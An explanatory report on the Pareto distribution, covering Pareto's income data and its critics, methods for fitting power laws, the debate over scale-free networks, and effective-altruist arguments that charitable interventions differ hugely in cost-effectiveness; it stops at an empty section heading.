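# The Pareto distribution and heavy-tailed reasoning about impact

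## Pareto's law of incomes and the distribution named after him

The Pareto distribution is a probability distribution for quantities in which most cases are small and a few very large ones hold much of the total. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist who noticed in the 1890s that the number of people with high incomes falls in a regular way as income rises. Statisticians have since applied the same formula to the sizes of cities, insurance losses and oil fields. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, think that in charity and research, too, a small number of programmes or people account for a large part of the good done. How far that reasoning holds depends both on data about charities and researchers and on what a heavy tail implies. This report starts with income because the data are old and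 plentiful and the mistakes are well documented.

### The tax tables

Pareto worked for the Italian railways and then managed a firm in Tuscany before he succeeded Léon Walras in the chair of political economy at Lausanne in 1893. Barbut, in *Pareto, Vilfredo Federigo Samaso*, dates his discovery about incomes to 1895. Pareto used tax statistics that gave the number of taxpayers above each of a series of income levels. Persky (1992), in *Retrospectives*, reports that the data came from England, a number of Italian cities, several German states, Paris and Peru. For each table, Pareto plotted income, x, against the number of people with at least that income, N. He used double logarithmic paper, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so £100 is as far from £1,000 as £1,000 is from £10,000. Each time the points lay close to a straight line, and the lines had roughly the same slope.

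A straight line on such paper means that log N = log A − α log x, or N = A/x^α, where A is a constant and α, the tail exponent, is the steepness of the line. If α is 1.5, doubling the income level cuts the number of people above it by a factor of about 2.8, whether the doubling starts from £200 or £20,000.

*Strong, Weak and False Inverse Power Laws* (Perline, 2005) reproduces one of Pareto's original tables, for Great Britain in 1893–94. It lists 400,648 people with incomes above £150, 22,896 above £1,000 and 1,104 above £10,000. (Perline heads the column "frequencies", but the figures only make sense as running totals, because otherwise the band from £1,000 to £2,000 would hold fewer people than the band from £900 to £1,000.) The slope is 1.40 between £150 and £10,000, but about 1.5 below £1,000 and about 1.3 above it, so the line is nearly straight, with a slight bend.

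*The New Theories of Economics*, an English-language article Pareto published in 1897, gives the formula as N = A/(x+b)^α, with b close to zero for total incomes and α between 1 and 2, and restricts it to incomes a little above the minimum. Pareto considered the law empirical and allowed that it might one day meet an exception, but since the statistics so far showed none, he thought economists could "provisionally" accept it as universal. He compared it to Kepler's law in astronomy, as a regularity that still needed a theory like Newton's to explain it.

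The version of Pareto's law that became famous was bolder. *Skewed Wealth Distributions* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2016) quotes Paul Samuelson's 1965 wording, according to which the distribution of income is the same in all places and times and neither institutions nor taxes can change it. If that were true, the poor could gain only from growth in total income, not from a larger share of it.

Pareto's own slopes fit this badly. Atkinson (2016), in *Pareto and the upper tail of the income distribution in the UK*, points out that they ranged from 1.35 for England in 1879–80 to 1.73 for Prussia in 1881. Atkinson also found that the English figures Pareto used for 1843 and 1879–80 counted tax assessments on trades and professions, not personal incomes. Britain taxed each source of income under a separate schedule. A partnership made one return, and a person with several businesses could appear several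 times.

### What follows from the formula

Dividing N by the total number of cases turns Pareto's line into a probability distribution. Above a minimum x_m, the share of cases larger than x is

S(x) = (x_m/x)^α.

The mean equals the minimum plus the area under S(x) beyond it, which is x_m + x_m/(α−1), or αx_m/(α−1). The area is finite only if α is greater than 1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of a sample keeps climbing as more cases come in, because sooner or later a new case outweighs all the earlier ones. The variance depends on the squares of the values, so it is finite only if the tail is thinner, with α greater than 2. All the slopes in the range just given are below 2, so under Pareto's law the standard deviation of incomes would never stabilize, however many taxpayers one counted.

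The distribution also has the same shape above any threshold. Among the cases above a threshold t, the share larger than x is (x_m/x)^α divided by (x_m/t)^α. This equals (t/x)^α, which is the original formula with t as the new minimum. The average of everything above t is therefore α/(α−1) times t. With α = 1.5, people with more than £100,000 average £300,000, and people with more than £1 million average £3 million.

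The same result gives the top share, the fraction of the total held by the top fraction p of cases. The group's threshold is t = x_m p^(−1/α), and its average is αt/(α−1). Multiplying that average by the group's size p and dividing by the overall mean gives p × t/x_m, so the top share is p^(1−1/α).

The main alternative to the Pareto distribution is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve. In *Pareto's Law and the Problem of Mathematically Describing the Frequency Distribution*, Macaulay (1922) quotes J. C. Kapteyn's illustration of how one arises. A thousand men start trading with equal capital. Some years later one has £100 and another £100,000, and a price change that brings the first £10 will bring the second £10,000. Each such change multiplies a man's capital by some factor. The logarithms of these factors add up, and the sum of many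 independent influences tends towards a normal distribution.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, so that one standard deviation upward multiplies a value by e^σ (2.7 for σ = 1, 7.4 for σ = 2). In a lognormal distribution, the top fraction p of cases holds a share Φ(σ − z) of the total, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and z is the normal quantile at 1 − p (about 0.84 for the top 20 per cent and 2.33 for the top 1 per cent). This is because weighting each case by its size shifts the distribution of the logarithms σ standard deviations to the right, so a threshold that was z standard deviations above the mean is now only z − σ above it.

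| Distribution | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 80% | 53% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 58% | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 45% | 10% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 56% | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 88% | 37% |

A lognormal with σ = 1 and a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 give the top fifth almost the same share, but the top 1 per cent holds more than twice as much under the second. So a single figure for the top fifth says little about which distribution produced it, or about how much the very best cases hold. Both distributions are heavy-tailed in the sense that they fall more slowly than any exponential. (Usage varies: Benhabib and Bisin call the lognormal thin-tailed, because far enough out it falls faster than any power law.)

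Lognormal and Pareto distributions can arise from similar causes. Proportional gains and losses alone produce a lognormal distribution that spreads wider every year. Benhabib and Bisin describe a model that D. G. Champernowne published in 1953, in which fortunes move up and down by fixed proportions, shrink on average, and cannot fall below a floor. Under these conditions, the distribution of fortunes settles into a Pareto distribution.

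The table also shows that the "80/20 rule" is a special case. The top 20 per cent hold 80 per cent only if 0.2^(1−1/α) = 0.8, which gives α = log 5/log 4, or about 1.16. Pareto's slopes of 1.35 to 1.73 would give the top fifth between 66 and 51 per cent, assuming, generously, that the formula covered the whole population. The general rule came from Joseph Juran, an American quality-control engineer who read Pareto in 1941 and applied the idea to manufacturing, arguing that a "vital few" causes produce most of the defects. The rule is a handy maxim for deciding which fault to fix first, but it is not a law. The two numbers need not add up to 100, since one is a share of causes and the other a share of effects.

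### The objections

Extended to low incomes, Pareto's straight line implies an unlimited number of people with almost no income. The British statistician Josiah Stamp, whom Perline quotes, observed in 1914 that the law, strictly applied, would put an enormous population below subsistence. Pareto knew of this problem and tried to deal with it by adding constants to his later formulas. But he could not have seen the lower part of the curve in the tax tables, which left out low incomes. The British table of 1893–94 covered only incomes above £150, at a time when farm workers averaged about £40 a year, and the 400,648 people in it were little more than 1% of the population. Perline shows that the top part of a lognormal sample can also look convincingly straight on a log-log plot. Modern tests of fit try to rule out this possibility.

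F. Y. Edgeworth, Britain's leading statistical economist, objected instead that a close fit does not prove a curve is the right one, since astronomers once fitted the planets' movements well enough with cycles and epicycles.

Frederick Macaulay made the most thorough critique of Pareto's law. He worked through the new American income-tax returns for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He first objected to Pareto's method of fitting lines to running totals, and instead counted the people in each income band. For the German state of Oldenburg, Pareto's straight line implied that 91,222 people had incomes above 300 marks, but the data included 54,309. For the United States in 1916, the best-fitting line predicted 139,096 returns between $4,000 and $5,000, but there were 72,027.

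Such errors, of 20 or 30 per cent, hardly show on the chart because its scale is compressed to cover a huge range. In the American returns, there were 100,000 times as many people above $2,000 as above $5 million. The errors were also systematic. The data curved smoothly across the fitted line, which usually means that the line has the wrong shape.

Macaulay's second point was that straightness in a tail "signifies relatively little", because so many kinds of distribution have it. The tails of hourly wages were at least as straight as those of incomes, and far steeper. When converted to Pareto's α, the slopes of his wage tails mostly ran from about 3 to 5, and those of his income tails from about 1.4 to 2. The tail was also a poor guide to the rest of the distribution. Wages in meat-packing in 1917 and in manufacturing in 1900 had similar upper tails, yet the manufacturing wages were more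 than one and a half times as spread out relative to their average. Macaulay suspected that no single curve could fit, since an income distribution mixes two populations. In 1918 wages and salaries made up 75 per cent of the income reported between $1,000 and $2,000, but 3 per cent of the income reported above $500,000.

The slopes also differed. Pareto's Prussian figures moved between 1.60 and 1.89, and his figure for Basle was 1.25. In the United States the slope rose from 1.42 in 1915 to 1.69 in 1918. Despite this seemingly small change, Macaulay found that, after adjusting for population and average income, the number of people with 12 to 13 times the average income had risen by 42 per cent and the number with 1,200 to 1,300 times the average had fallen by 55 per cent. He did not believe higher wartime surtaxes explained much of this.

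Part of the defence of Pareto is that he had already given up the dogmatic version of his law. His *Manuel* warned that empirical laws have little or no value outside the limits within which they were found to hold. Macaulay, who translated the passage, said his criticism was not aimed mainly at Pareto. Persky, who recounts the attack and the counterattack by Pareto's defenders, concedes the excesses of the "Paretian camp followers" but still finds "the feel of structure behind income distributions".

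Macaulay's figures show that the slope is not constant and that the distribution of income across a whole society can't be inferred from its tail. They are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the number of people with high incomes falls roughly as a power of income. His fitted lines for the United States, with slopes between 1.42 and 1.73 over six years, are a fair rough summary of incomes from a few thousand dollars to several million, but they are not accurate within individual income bands.

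### Whether a higher α means more inequality

For decades economists disagreed about whether a lower exponent α meant more inequality or less. Pareto held that inequality falls when the poor become a smaller part of the population. With a minimum income h, the share of people above any level x is (h/x)^α, which rises when α falls. He therefore took a lower α to mean less inequality and, seeing α decline in the most advanced countries, concluded that nineteenth-century capitalism was reducing inequality. Rodolfo Benini, Costantino Bresciani Turroni and Corrado Gini took a lower α to mean more inequality.

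Both sides could be right about the arithmetic, as an example shows. If the minimum income is fixed at 100 and α falls from 2 to 1.5, the share of people with more than 500 rises from 4 to 9 per cent, and the average income rises from 200 to 300. Fewer people are near the bottom, which was what Pareto cared about. But the top 1 per cent now receive 22 per cent of all income instead of 10, which most people would call more inequality. If the average stays at 200 instead, the same fall in α lowers the minimum to 67, a change that is hard to defend on either definition of welfare. John Chipman drew this distinction in the 1970s to rehabilitate Pareto, whose reading makes sense when the minimum is fixed.

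A printing error in Pareto's *Cours d'économie politique* added to the confusion by reversing his definition. Maccabelli (2009), in *Measuring Inequality*, argues that the misprint misled only one important reader, the American economist Allyn Young, and that the real problem was Pareto's use of an ordinary word to mean something else. Pareto later regretted the wording. Modern usage follows his critics. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) states that the larger α is, the less unequal the distribution, and adds Champernowne's caution that α is a useful measure only for high incomes.

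### The exponent since Pareto

In *The Pareto-Levy Law* (1960), the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot distinguished a "strongest" form of the law, which fixes α at 3/2, from a "strong" form, which leaves α open, and a weak form, which covers only the top of the distribution. The British record contradicts the strongest form, because α has moved too much within a century to look like a constant of human society. Atkinson applied Pareto's own method to the top 5 per cent of incomes in the United Kingdom and found an α of 1.46 in 1918–19, 2.96 in 1979 and 1.72 in 2013–14. If the formula held exactly, the average income above any high threshold would have been 3.2 times the threshold in 1918–19, 1.5 times in 1979 and 2.4 times in 2013–14.

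The shape of the distribution also changed. One can estimate α from a tax table in three ways, using the income levels, the numbers of people or the amounts they received, and all three agree if the tail is truly Pareto. Atkinson's estimates were 2.45, 2.46 and 2.48 for 1969–70, but 1.46, 1.58 and 1.67 for 1918–19, because incomes at the very top were then lower than the straight line predicts. Since the 1970s the curve has bent the other way, with the very highest incomes rising further above other high incomes than a single exponent allows.

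For wealth, Benhabib and Bisin cite an α of 1.49 among the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list between 1988 and 2003. This is very close to the figure Pareto's followers thought universal, but it comes from a small group in one country and period. The law describes only the top few per cent reasonably well, and researchers have to estimate its exponent afresh for each country and period.

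## Mandelbrot's revival and the dispute over fitting power laws

By the mid-twentieth century, Pareto's law had a poor reputation among economists. Mandelbrot (1962), in *Towards a Revival of the Statistical Law of Pareto*, blamed this partly on Macaulay, whose critique he admired but thought only half right. He accepted that α changes between countries and years and that the law fails for small incomes. But he rejected the idea that a curve is useless if the data cross it a few times. When physicists found that real gases depart from Boyle's law, they kept the law and called a gas that obeys it "perfect", because the approximation was simple and often good enough.

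Mandelbrot defended the weak form of Pareto's law. It requires only that the share of cases above x, divided by (x/x₀)^(−α), approaches 1 as x grows, where x₀ sets the scale. The distribution can have any shape below the tail.

### Distributions that keep their form

In 1960 Mandelbrot asked why incomes followed the same law even when different tables defined "income" differently. Some tables include capital gains or payment in kind and others don't, and some combine the incomes of a whole household. Each reported income is therefore a sum of some of the possible parts. If the law holds under all these definitions, then the sum of two independent incomes that follow it must also follow it, apart from a change of scale and starting point.

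Probability theorists call a distribution with this property stable. The normal distribution is the only stable distribution with a finite variance. The French mathematician Paul Lévy had already worked out all the others, whose tails follow the weak Pareto law with α below 2. Mandelbrot gave the name "Pareto–Lévy" to those with α between 1 and 2 and a long tail only on the right.

This explanation of the income data has two weaknesses. It assumes that the parts of a person's income are independent, which is a strong idealization. It also works only for α between 1 and 2, but the British exponent later reached 2.96. Mandelbrot noted that α had recently risen above 2 in highly organized industrial societies.

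Mandelbrot had more success with cotton prices in *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963). The standard model of prices, which Louis Bachelier proposed in 1900, assumes that price changes are independent and normally distributed. The typical change over T days is then √T times the typical daily change. But prices made too many large jumps to fit this model, and the average squared change in cotton prices kept moving erratically even in very long records. Mandelbrot replaced the normal distribution with a stable one with α = 1.7, so that the typical change grows as T^(1/1.7). Over 30 days this gives 7.4 times the daily change instead of 5.5.

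Mandelbrot plotted the rises and falls in cotton prices separately for daily New York prices in 1900–05, a daily American index for 1944–58, and monthly prices for 1880–1940. If the model was right, all six graphs should have been the same curve shifted sideways, and only one departed slightly from that curve. However, Mandelbrot compared the curves by eye, and expected to have to revise the assumption that successive changes are independent. The largest changes between monthly average prices were also smaller than the model predicted. His evidence that changes in cotton prices have very heavy tails is much stronger than his evidence for this particular distribution.

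### What infinite variance does to averages

When α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and a sample average approaches the true mean only slowly. The spread of the sum of n independent cases grows as n^(1/α), so the typical error of the average shrinks as n^(1/α − 1). "Typical error" here means something like the range that contains the middle half of the errors, because the standard deviation is infinite. Halving the error takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data.

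| Distribution | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 4 times | 100 times |
| α = 1.7 | 5.4 times | 270 times |
| α = 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| α = 1.16 | about 150 times | about 18 million times |

The errors also tend to be underestimates. With α = 1.16, the exponent behind the 80/20 rule, the top 1 per cent of cases hold 53 per cent of the total. A random sample of 100 misses all of these cases 37 per cent of the time, and its expected average is then less than half the true mean. A researcher could not detect the problem from the sample alone, because its spread would look moderate.

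Mandelbrot agreed that nothing real has infinite variance, since there is only so much money or cotton in the world. He called the variance infinite to mean that the sample was too small to estimate it, as shown by an estimate that still changes widely at the end of the data. A model that depends on the exact variance is then fragile. Statisticians accept similar unrealistic assumptions elsewhere, such as when they use the normal distribution for human heights even though it allows heights below zero.

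### How power laws arise

When random gains and losses simply multiply, as in Kapteyn's example of the traders, fortunes become lognormal, and their σ grows as the square root of time. If one year's changes have a σ of 0.2, the σ of fortunes reaches 1 after 25 years and 2 after 100.

The floor and the downward drift in Champernowne's model produce a Pareto distribution instead. Suppose incomes form a ladder, with each rung 10 per cent above the one below. Every year a person climbs one rung with probability p or drops one with a larger probability q, and nobody can fall off the bottom. In equilibrium, as many people climb from one rung to the next as drop back, so each rung holds p/q times as many people as the rung below it. The number of people on a rung therefore falls by a fixed percentage each time income rises by a fixed percentage, which is Pareto's law, with α = ln(q/p)/ln 1.1. If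 drops are 15 per cent more likely than climbs, α is about 1.5.

Without the floor, everyone drifts downwards for ever and there is no equilibrium. Mandelbrot compared the model to particles in a tube. Gravity pulls them down while heat scatters them upwards, and they settle into a steady pattern only if the tube has a bottom. He thought the extra assumptions that separate the Pareto from the lognormal case had "no intuitive meaning" in economics, and so found neither explanation convincing.

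In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a model of a growing text in which word counts never shrink. Each word added is new to the text with probability a. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen with probability proportional to how often that word has already appeared. A word that has appeared k times in t words gains (1−a)k/t appearances per step on average, so if it entered at step s, its count by step t is about (t/s)^(1−a). To have more than k appearances, it must have entered before step t × k^(−1/(1−a)). New words arrive at a steady rate, so the share of distinct words with more than k appearances is k^(−1/(1−a)), a power law with α = 1/(1−a). If a third of the words added are new, α is 1.5. This process is called cumulative advantage or, in research on networks, preferential attachment.

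A power-law tail can't tell us which of these processes produced it, and Mandelbrot's work on invariance adds a further reason for caution. Suppose several independent quantities have tails C₁x^(−α), C₂x^(−α) and so on. There are three common ways in which they might be combined before a researcher sees them:

- Mixture: if the data pool cases from several sources, the tail is the weighted average of the separate tails.
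- Selection of the maximum: the largest of the quantities exceeds x if any one of them does. For large x two of them hardly ever do so together, so the separate tails add up.
- Addition: the tail of the sum is the same as the tail of the maximum, because a very large sum nearly always comes from one very large part.

In each case, α stays the same. Mandelbrot argued that, with some qualifications, no other type of distribution keeps its form under all three. Economic figures have usually been through such steps, since firms merge and tax offices pool different sources of income. A power law in the final data therefore suggests that something earlier had a power-law tail, but doesn't identify it. Mandelbrot admitted that this leaves the origin of the earlier tail unexplained. He suggested that the tails might start in nature, because the sizes of oil fields and the values of some mines also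 follow Pareto's law.

Mandelbrot (1962), in *Paretian Distributions and Income Maximizations*, showed that one economy can contain several kinds of tail. In his model, pay depends on several independent abilities, each with the same tail exponent α, and people take the best offer they get. If high pay in an occupation requires w abilities to be exceptional at once, the small probabilities multiply and the occupation's exponent is wα. With α = 1.5, two or three abilities give exponents of 3 or 4.5, within the range Macaulay found for wages. With more than three, high incomes become too rare for anyone to measure the exponent, and incomes in the occupation look lognormal, although no one's income grew by repeated multiplication.

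### Estimating the exponent

Mandelbrot, like Pareto, judged fits mainly from graphs, and he knew their limits. A sample of 1,000 cases covers three powers of ten in frequency but only 3/α powers of ten in size. If α is above 3, the sizes cover less than one power of ten, and he thought such estimates of α should not be trusted. He argued that a straight line with a shallow slope is much better evidence of a power law.

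Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested how well regression recovers a known exponent. They drew 10,000 values from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. (Their α is the density exponent, which is 1 higher.) A line fitted to the logarithms of a histogram gave 0.39, with a stated error of 0.05. Such a fit gives a bin with one case as much weight as a bin with thousands, and it drops empty bins, which flattens the line.

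Fitting a line to the running totals, which is closer to what Pareto did, gave a much better estimate of 1.487. But this still missed the true value by more than forty times the stated error of 0.0003. The stated error was too small because the regression formula treats the errors of the points as independent. Each running total includes all the larger cases, so the errors of neighbouring points are correlated. A high R² does not show that the data follow a power law, because a line can explain most of the variance even when they do not.

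The better method is maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed data most probable. The density above x_m is αx_m^α/x^(α+1), so the log-likelihood of n cases is

n ln α + nα ln x_m − (α+1) Σ ln x_i.

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = n/Σ ln(x_i/x_m),

with a standard error of about α/√n. On the simulated data this method gave 1.50 ± 0.02.

With small samples, even the right formula leaves a lot of uncertainty. An estimate of α = 1.5 from 100 cases has a standard error of 0.15, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from 1.2 to 1.8. The top 1 per cent would hold 46 per cent of the total if α were 1.2, but only 13 per cent if it were 1.8.

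The formula also assumes that the threshold x_m is known. Setting it too low biases the estimate by including cases that don't belong to the tail, and setting it too high discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues fit α above each possible threshold and choose the threshold that gives the smallest maximum vertical gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 or more cases in the tail. The standard error above ignores uncertainty about the threshold, so they suggest resampling the data and repeating the whole procedure to see how much the estimates of x_m and α vary.

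### Testing the fit

Any data set yields some α, whether or not it follows a power law. To check, Clauset and colleagues generate a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. They fit each one from scratch, including its threshold, and record its gap. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real one. If it is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. (A high p-value is good news for the power law here, unlike in most uses of p-values.)

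A data set that passes may still fit another distribution just as well, so they also calculate how probable the tail data are under the best-fitting power law and the best-fitting lognormal. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is positive if the power law fits better, and a further test shows whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

They applied these methods to 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws, and 17 passed. The seven failures included earthquakes, wildfires, links to websites and the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans in 2003, although the α of 1.49 that Benhabib and Bisin cite for wealth also comes from the *Forbes* list. Four of the passes (wars, blackouts, bird sightings and religions) are weak evidence because they had fewer than 100 cases in the tail, and simulated lognormal samples of that size pass too. American cities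 passed comfortably, but only for the largest 580 of 19,447.

The comparison with the lognormal was mostly inconclusive. It ruled out the lognormal only for the sizes of web files, which the power law did not fit either. Clauset and colleagues found the power law truly convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*.

An example shows why lognormal and Pareto distributions are so hard to tell apart. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the one-in-1,000 case is 4.6 times as large as the one-in-100 case. The ratio is also 4.6 in a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, so a sample of a few thousand will rarely distinguish them. But the one-in-a-million case is about 130 times as large as the one-in-100 case under the lognormal and about 460 times as large under the Pareto. The choice of distribution therefore matters far more for guessing how good or bad the most extreme unseen cases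 might be than for describing the data in hand, where it makes little difference.

### Scale-free networks

The largest dispute over these methods concerns networks. A node's degree is its number of links, and a network is called scale-free if its nodes' degrees follow a power law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported this pattern in three networks and attributed it to preferential attachment. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, calls their paper one of the most influential and most controversial in the field.

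Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the tests just described to 928 networks, including social, biological and technological ones. They broke complicated networks down into simple graphs and graded the evidence:

- In 29 per cent of networks, at least half of the graphs passed the goodness-of-fit test.
- Only 4 per cent met the strictest standard, which also required α between 1 and 2, at least 50 nodes in the tail, and no better alternative, in almost every graph.
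- 49 per cent showed no evidence of a power law, either directly or in comparison with other distributions.

They also report that a lognormal fitted as well as or better than a power law in 88 per cent of networks, but this includes the 40 per cent in which the test was inconclusive. Counted the same way, the power law did as well as or better than the lognormal in 52 per cent. When the test did favour one distribution, it favoured the lognormal four times as often (48 per cent of networks against 12).

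The mix of networks affects the result somewhat but does not overturn it. Fungal growth networks made up 28 per cent of the collection, and none was scale-free. Without them, the share that passed the goodness-of-fit standard rises from 29 to 40 per cent, but the share that met the strictest standard rises only from 4 to 5 per cent.

In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues objected to the definition used in an earlier version of Broido and Clauset's paper. Broido and Clauset test for an exact power law above a threshold. Voitalov and colleagues think real processes are too noisy to produce one, just as friction keeps real objects from moving as they would in empty space. They require only that the share of nodes with degree above x equals ℓ(x)x^(−α), where ℓ varies slowly, meaning that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(x) approaches 1 for every fixed t as x grows. This condition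 is a looser version of Mandelbrot's weak law.

The logarithm is one such function. If the share is proportional to ln x × x^(−1.5), the slope on a log-log plot is 1.35 between 100 and 10,000 and 1.42 between 10,000 and 100 million. The tail exponent is exactly 1.5, but a large enough sample would fail a test for a pure power law.

Voitalov and colleagues estimated 1/α with three methods known to converge under this wider definition. They classed a set of degrees as power-law if all three estimates were above 1/4, which means α below 4. They found that 49 per cent of 35 undirected networks qualified. Of 49 directed networks, 24 per cent qualified for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82 per cent for at least one.

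The two papers' results differ partly because they set different upper limits on α. Voitalov and colleagues admit that their cut-off is arbitrary. If α must be below 2, as in Broido and Clauset's stricter grades, the share of undirected networks that qualify falls from 49 to 29 per cent. The papers also use different collections of networks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Under the wider definition, no test can reject a power law, because any finite set of data could come from a distribution whose tail changes shape just beyond the largest observation. Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge this and regard hypothesis testing here as impossible. Their result makes it reasonable to treat many networks as roughly Pareto in the tail, but it can't show that they are. Broido and Clauset's result is good evidence against the exact formula, but much weaker evidence against heavy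 tails in general, since a lognormal distribution is also heavy-tailed.

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) supports the defenders with a different test. Standard tests assume independent observations, but the degrees of linked nodes can be correlated, so the tests can wrongly reject a power law. The study drew smaller networks at random from larger ones and found that many of their degree distributions changed with size as physicists expect when a finite system cuts a power law short. In the same year, Holme argued that the subject need not be controversial if researchers adjusted their terminology, which seems right for much of the disagreement about percentages.

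Both camps agree that the degrees alone cannot show how a network grew, because different processes can produce the same distribution. Broido and Clauset also ran a test that requires no curve fitting. If α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, and the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree should keep rising as networks get larger. Across 3,662 sets of degrees, they found little sign of a rise as fast as infinite variance would require. Because they compared different networks rather than stages of the same one, the test can't settle any single case, but it suggests that infinite variance is not the general rule.

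## The claim that some interventions do far more good than others

The argument that charity has a heavy tail began with a table of health programmes in the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), which the World Bank published in 2006. DCP2 estimated the cost-effectiveness of about a hundred interventions, measuring benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A year of deafness counts as a third of a DALY, so someone who is deaf for ten years and then dies five years early accounts for 10/3 + 5, or about 8.3 DALYs.

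In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the 108 interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best was therefore 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. If every intervention received the same amount of money, the top fifth would produce 80 per cent of the benefit. Even among interventions for HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups averted about 1,400 times as many DALYs per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS.

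Ord concluded that moving money between programmes can do almost as much good as raising more of it. If one programme saves 1,000 lives and another saves 10,000 at the same cost, moving the money from the first to the second saves 9,000 more lives. Reasonable changes to the DALY weights, such as how bad deafness is compared with blindness, alter an estimate by a factor of two at most, which matters little when programmes differ by a factor of 100.

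Ord accepted that the true values may vary less than the estimates. Even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, he wrote, they would still differ by a factor of 150. But few donors are choosing between the best and the worst, and the same correction to the best intervention cuts it from 60 times the median to 6 times.

The mean is a better comparison than the median. Benjamin Todd's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a review for the effective altruism careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a donor who picks at random can expect the mean, because a random pick is sometimes one of the best. The DCP2 mean is 23 DALYs per $1,000, so the top estimate is 13 times what a random pick would achieve on average.

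### Lognormal or Pareto

Todd's review gives the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms in DCP2 as 0.96, which is a σ of 2.2 in natural logarithms. The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median, so DCP2's mean should be 11.5 times its median, but it is only 4.6 times. The top fifth's 80 per cent share also fits a σ of about 1.7 better than one of 2.2.

One reason is that the estimates are lopsided. The median is 250 times the worst estimate, while the best is only 60 times the median, so some of the spread comes from very poor interventions rather than very good ones. Chance may be another reason. With a σ of 2.2, half the total benefit would come from the top 1.4 per cent of interventions, and a sample of 107 would miss all of these about 23 per cent of the time.

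The third edition (2017) fits a lognormal better. Its log spread of 0.73 implies a mean 4.1 times the median, and the actual ratio is about 4. But a Pareto distribution with α = 1.11 also fits its 93 estimates, with a goodness-of-fit p-value of 0.79. In simulated samples of this size, estimates of α had a standard deviation of 0.27. The true α could easily be 1.4, which would give the top 1 per cent 27 per cent of the total, or it could be below 1, which would make the mean infinite. Whether the mean is finite, and its value if so, cannot be determined from these data.

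Estimation error also makes the tail look heavier than it is. In the simulations, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms had little effect: a true α of 1.15 was estimated as 1.11. With a standard deviation of 1, which means an estimate could easily be 2.7 times too high or too low, a true α of 1.8 was estimated as 1.11. The top 1 per cent hold 13 per cent of the total when α is 1.8, compared with 63 per cent when α is 1.11.

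### Prospecting for gold

In a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University compared doing good to mining for gold. Solar power depends mostly on how many panels you install, because sunlight is spread fairly evenly, but a gold miner needs to find the few rich seams. Cotton-Barratt used the DCP2 estimates as evidence that chances to do good are distributed more like gold than like sunlight.

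If some interventions do far more good than others, trying a few to see what works is a poor strategy, because a small sample often misses the best ones. Five interventions picked at random from DCP2 would include none of the top fifth about a third of the time.

Cotton-Barratt also argued that learning that an option is at the 90th percentile can be bad news, because it rules out the 99th, where most of the value is. He limited this claim to fairly extreme distributions. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.11, the 90th percentile is about a fifth below the mean, so the news is bad. The news is good if α is above about 1.16, or under a lognormal distribution with DCP2's σ of 2.2. In the actual DCP2 data, insecticide-treated bednets ranked eighth, around the 93rd percentile, and their estimate of 90 DALYs per $1,000 was four times the mean.

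His third point was that a project's value is roughly the product of three factors: how promising the area is, how good the intervention is compared with others in the area, and how well the team carries it out. A weak factor lowers the whole product, so a donor who finds a good intervention with a mediocre team should try to improve the team or find another one.

The three factors probably don't vary equally. Todd guesses that plausibly good organisations differ by only a factor of two in how well they run the same programme. Differences between areas are much larger. About 200 British public health interventions averaged one healthy year per £1,000, and even the top 2.5 per cent, at 15 healthy years per £1,000, did worse than the average intervention in DCP2.

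### The objection from effect sizes

In 2015 the economist Robin Hanson accused effective altruists of exaggerating these differences, as youth movements tend to do. He cited the economist Eva Vivalt's finding that the estimated effects of development programmes were close to normally distributed. If their cost-effectiveness were also normally distributed, there would be much less to gain from looking for the best programmes.

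In *Effectiveness* (2015), Jeff Kaufman replied that Vivalt's measure did not account for what a programme cost or how much its outcome mattered. Her data, from randomized trials collected by the research group AidGrade, gave effects in standard deviations of each outcome. Improved stoves that reduce chest pain by 0.51 standard deviations would therefore score the same as a deworming programme that raised children's height by 0.51 standard deviations. The effect also depends on the size of the programme, which can be arbitrary. Paying families $100 for sending a child to school will probably raise attendance more than paying them $10.

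This answers Hanson's objection, because dividing by cost and weighting by importance can both widen the distribution a lot. Todd found that dividing by cost widened it in DCP2 and the other data sets he checked, because expensive programmes did not reliably achieve more. Vivalt's result still matters to a donor choosing between programmes with the same aim and similar costs, because there may be no outstanding option. Kaufman conceded that the DCP2 numbers "aren't very good".

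### The harmful tail
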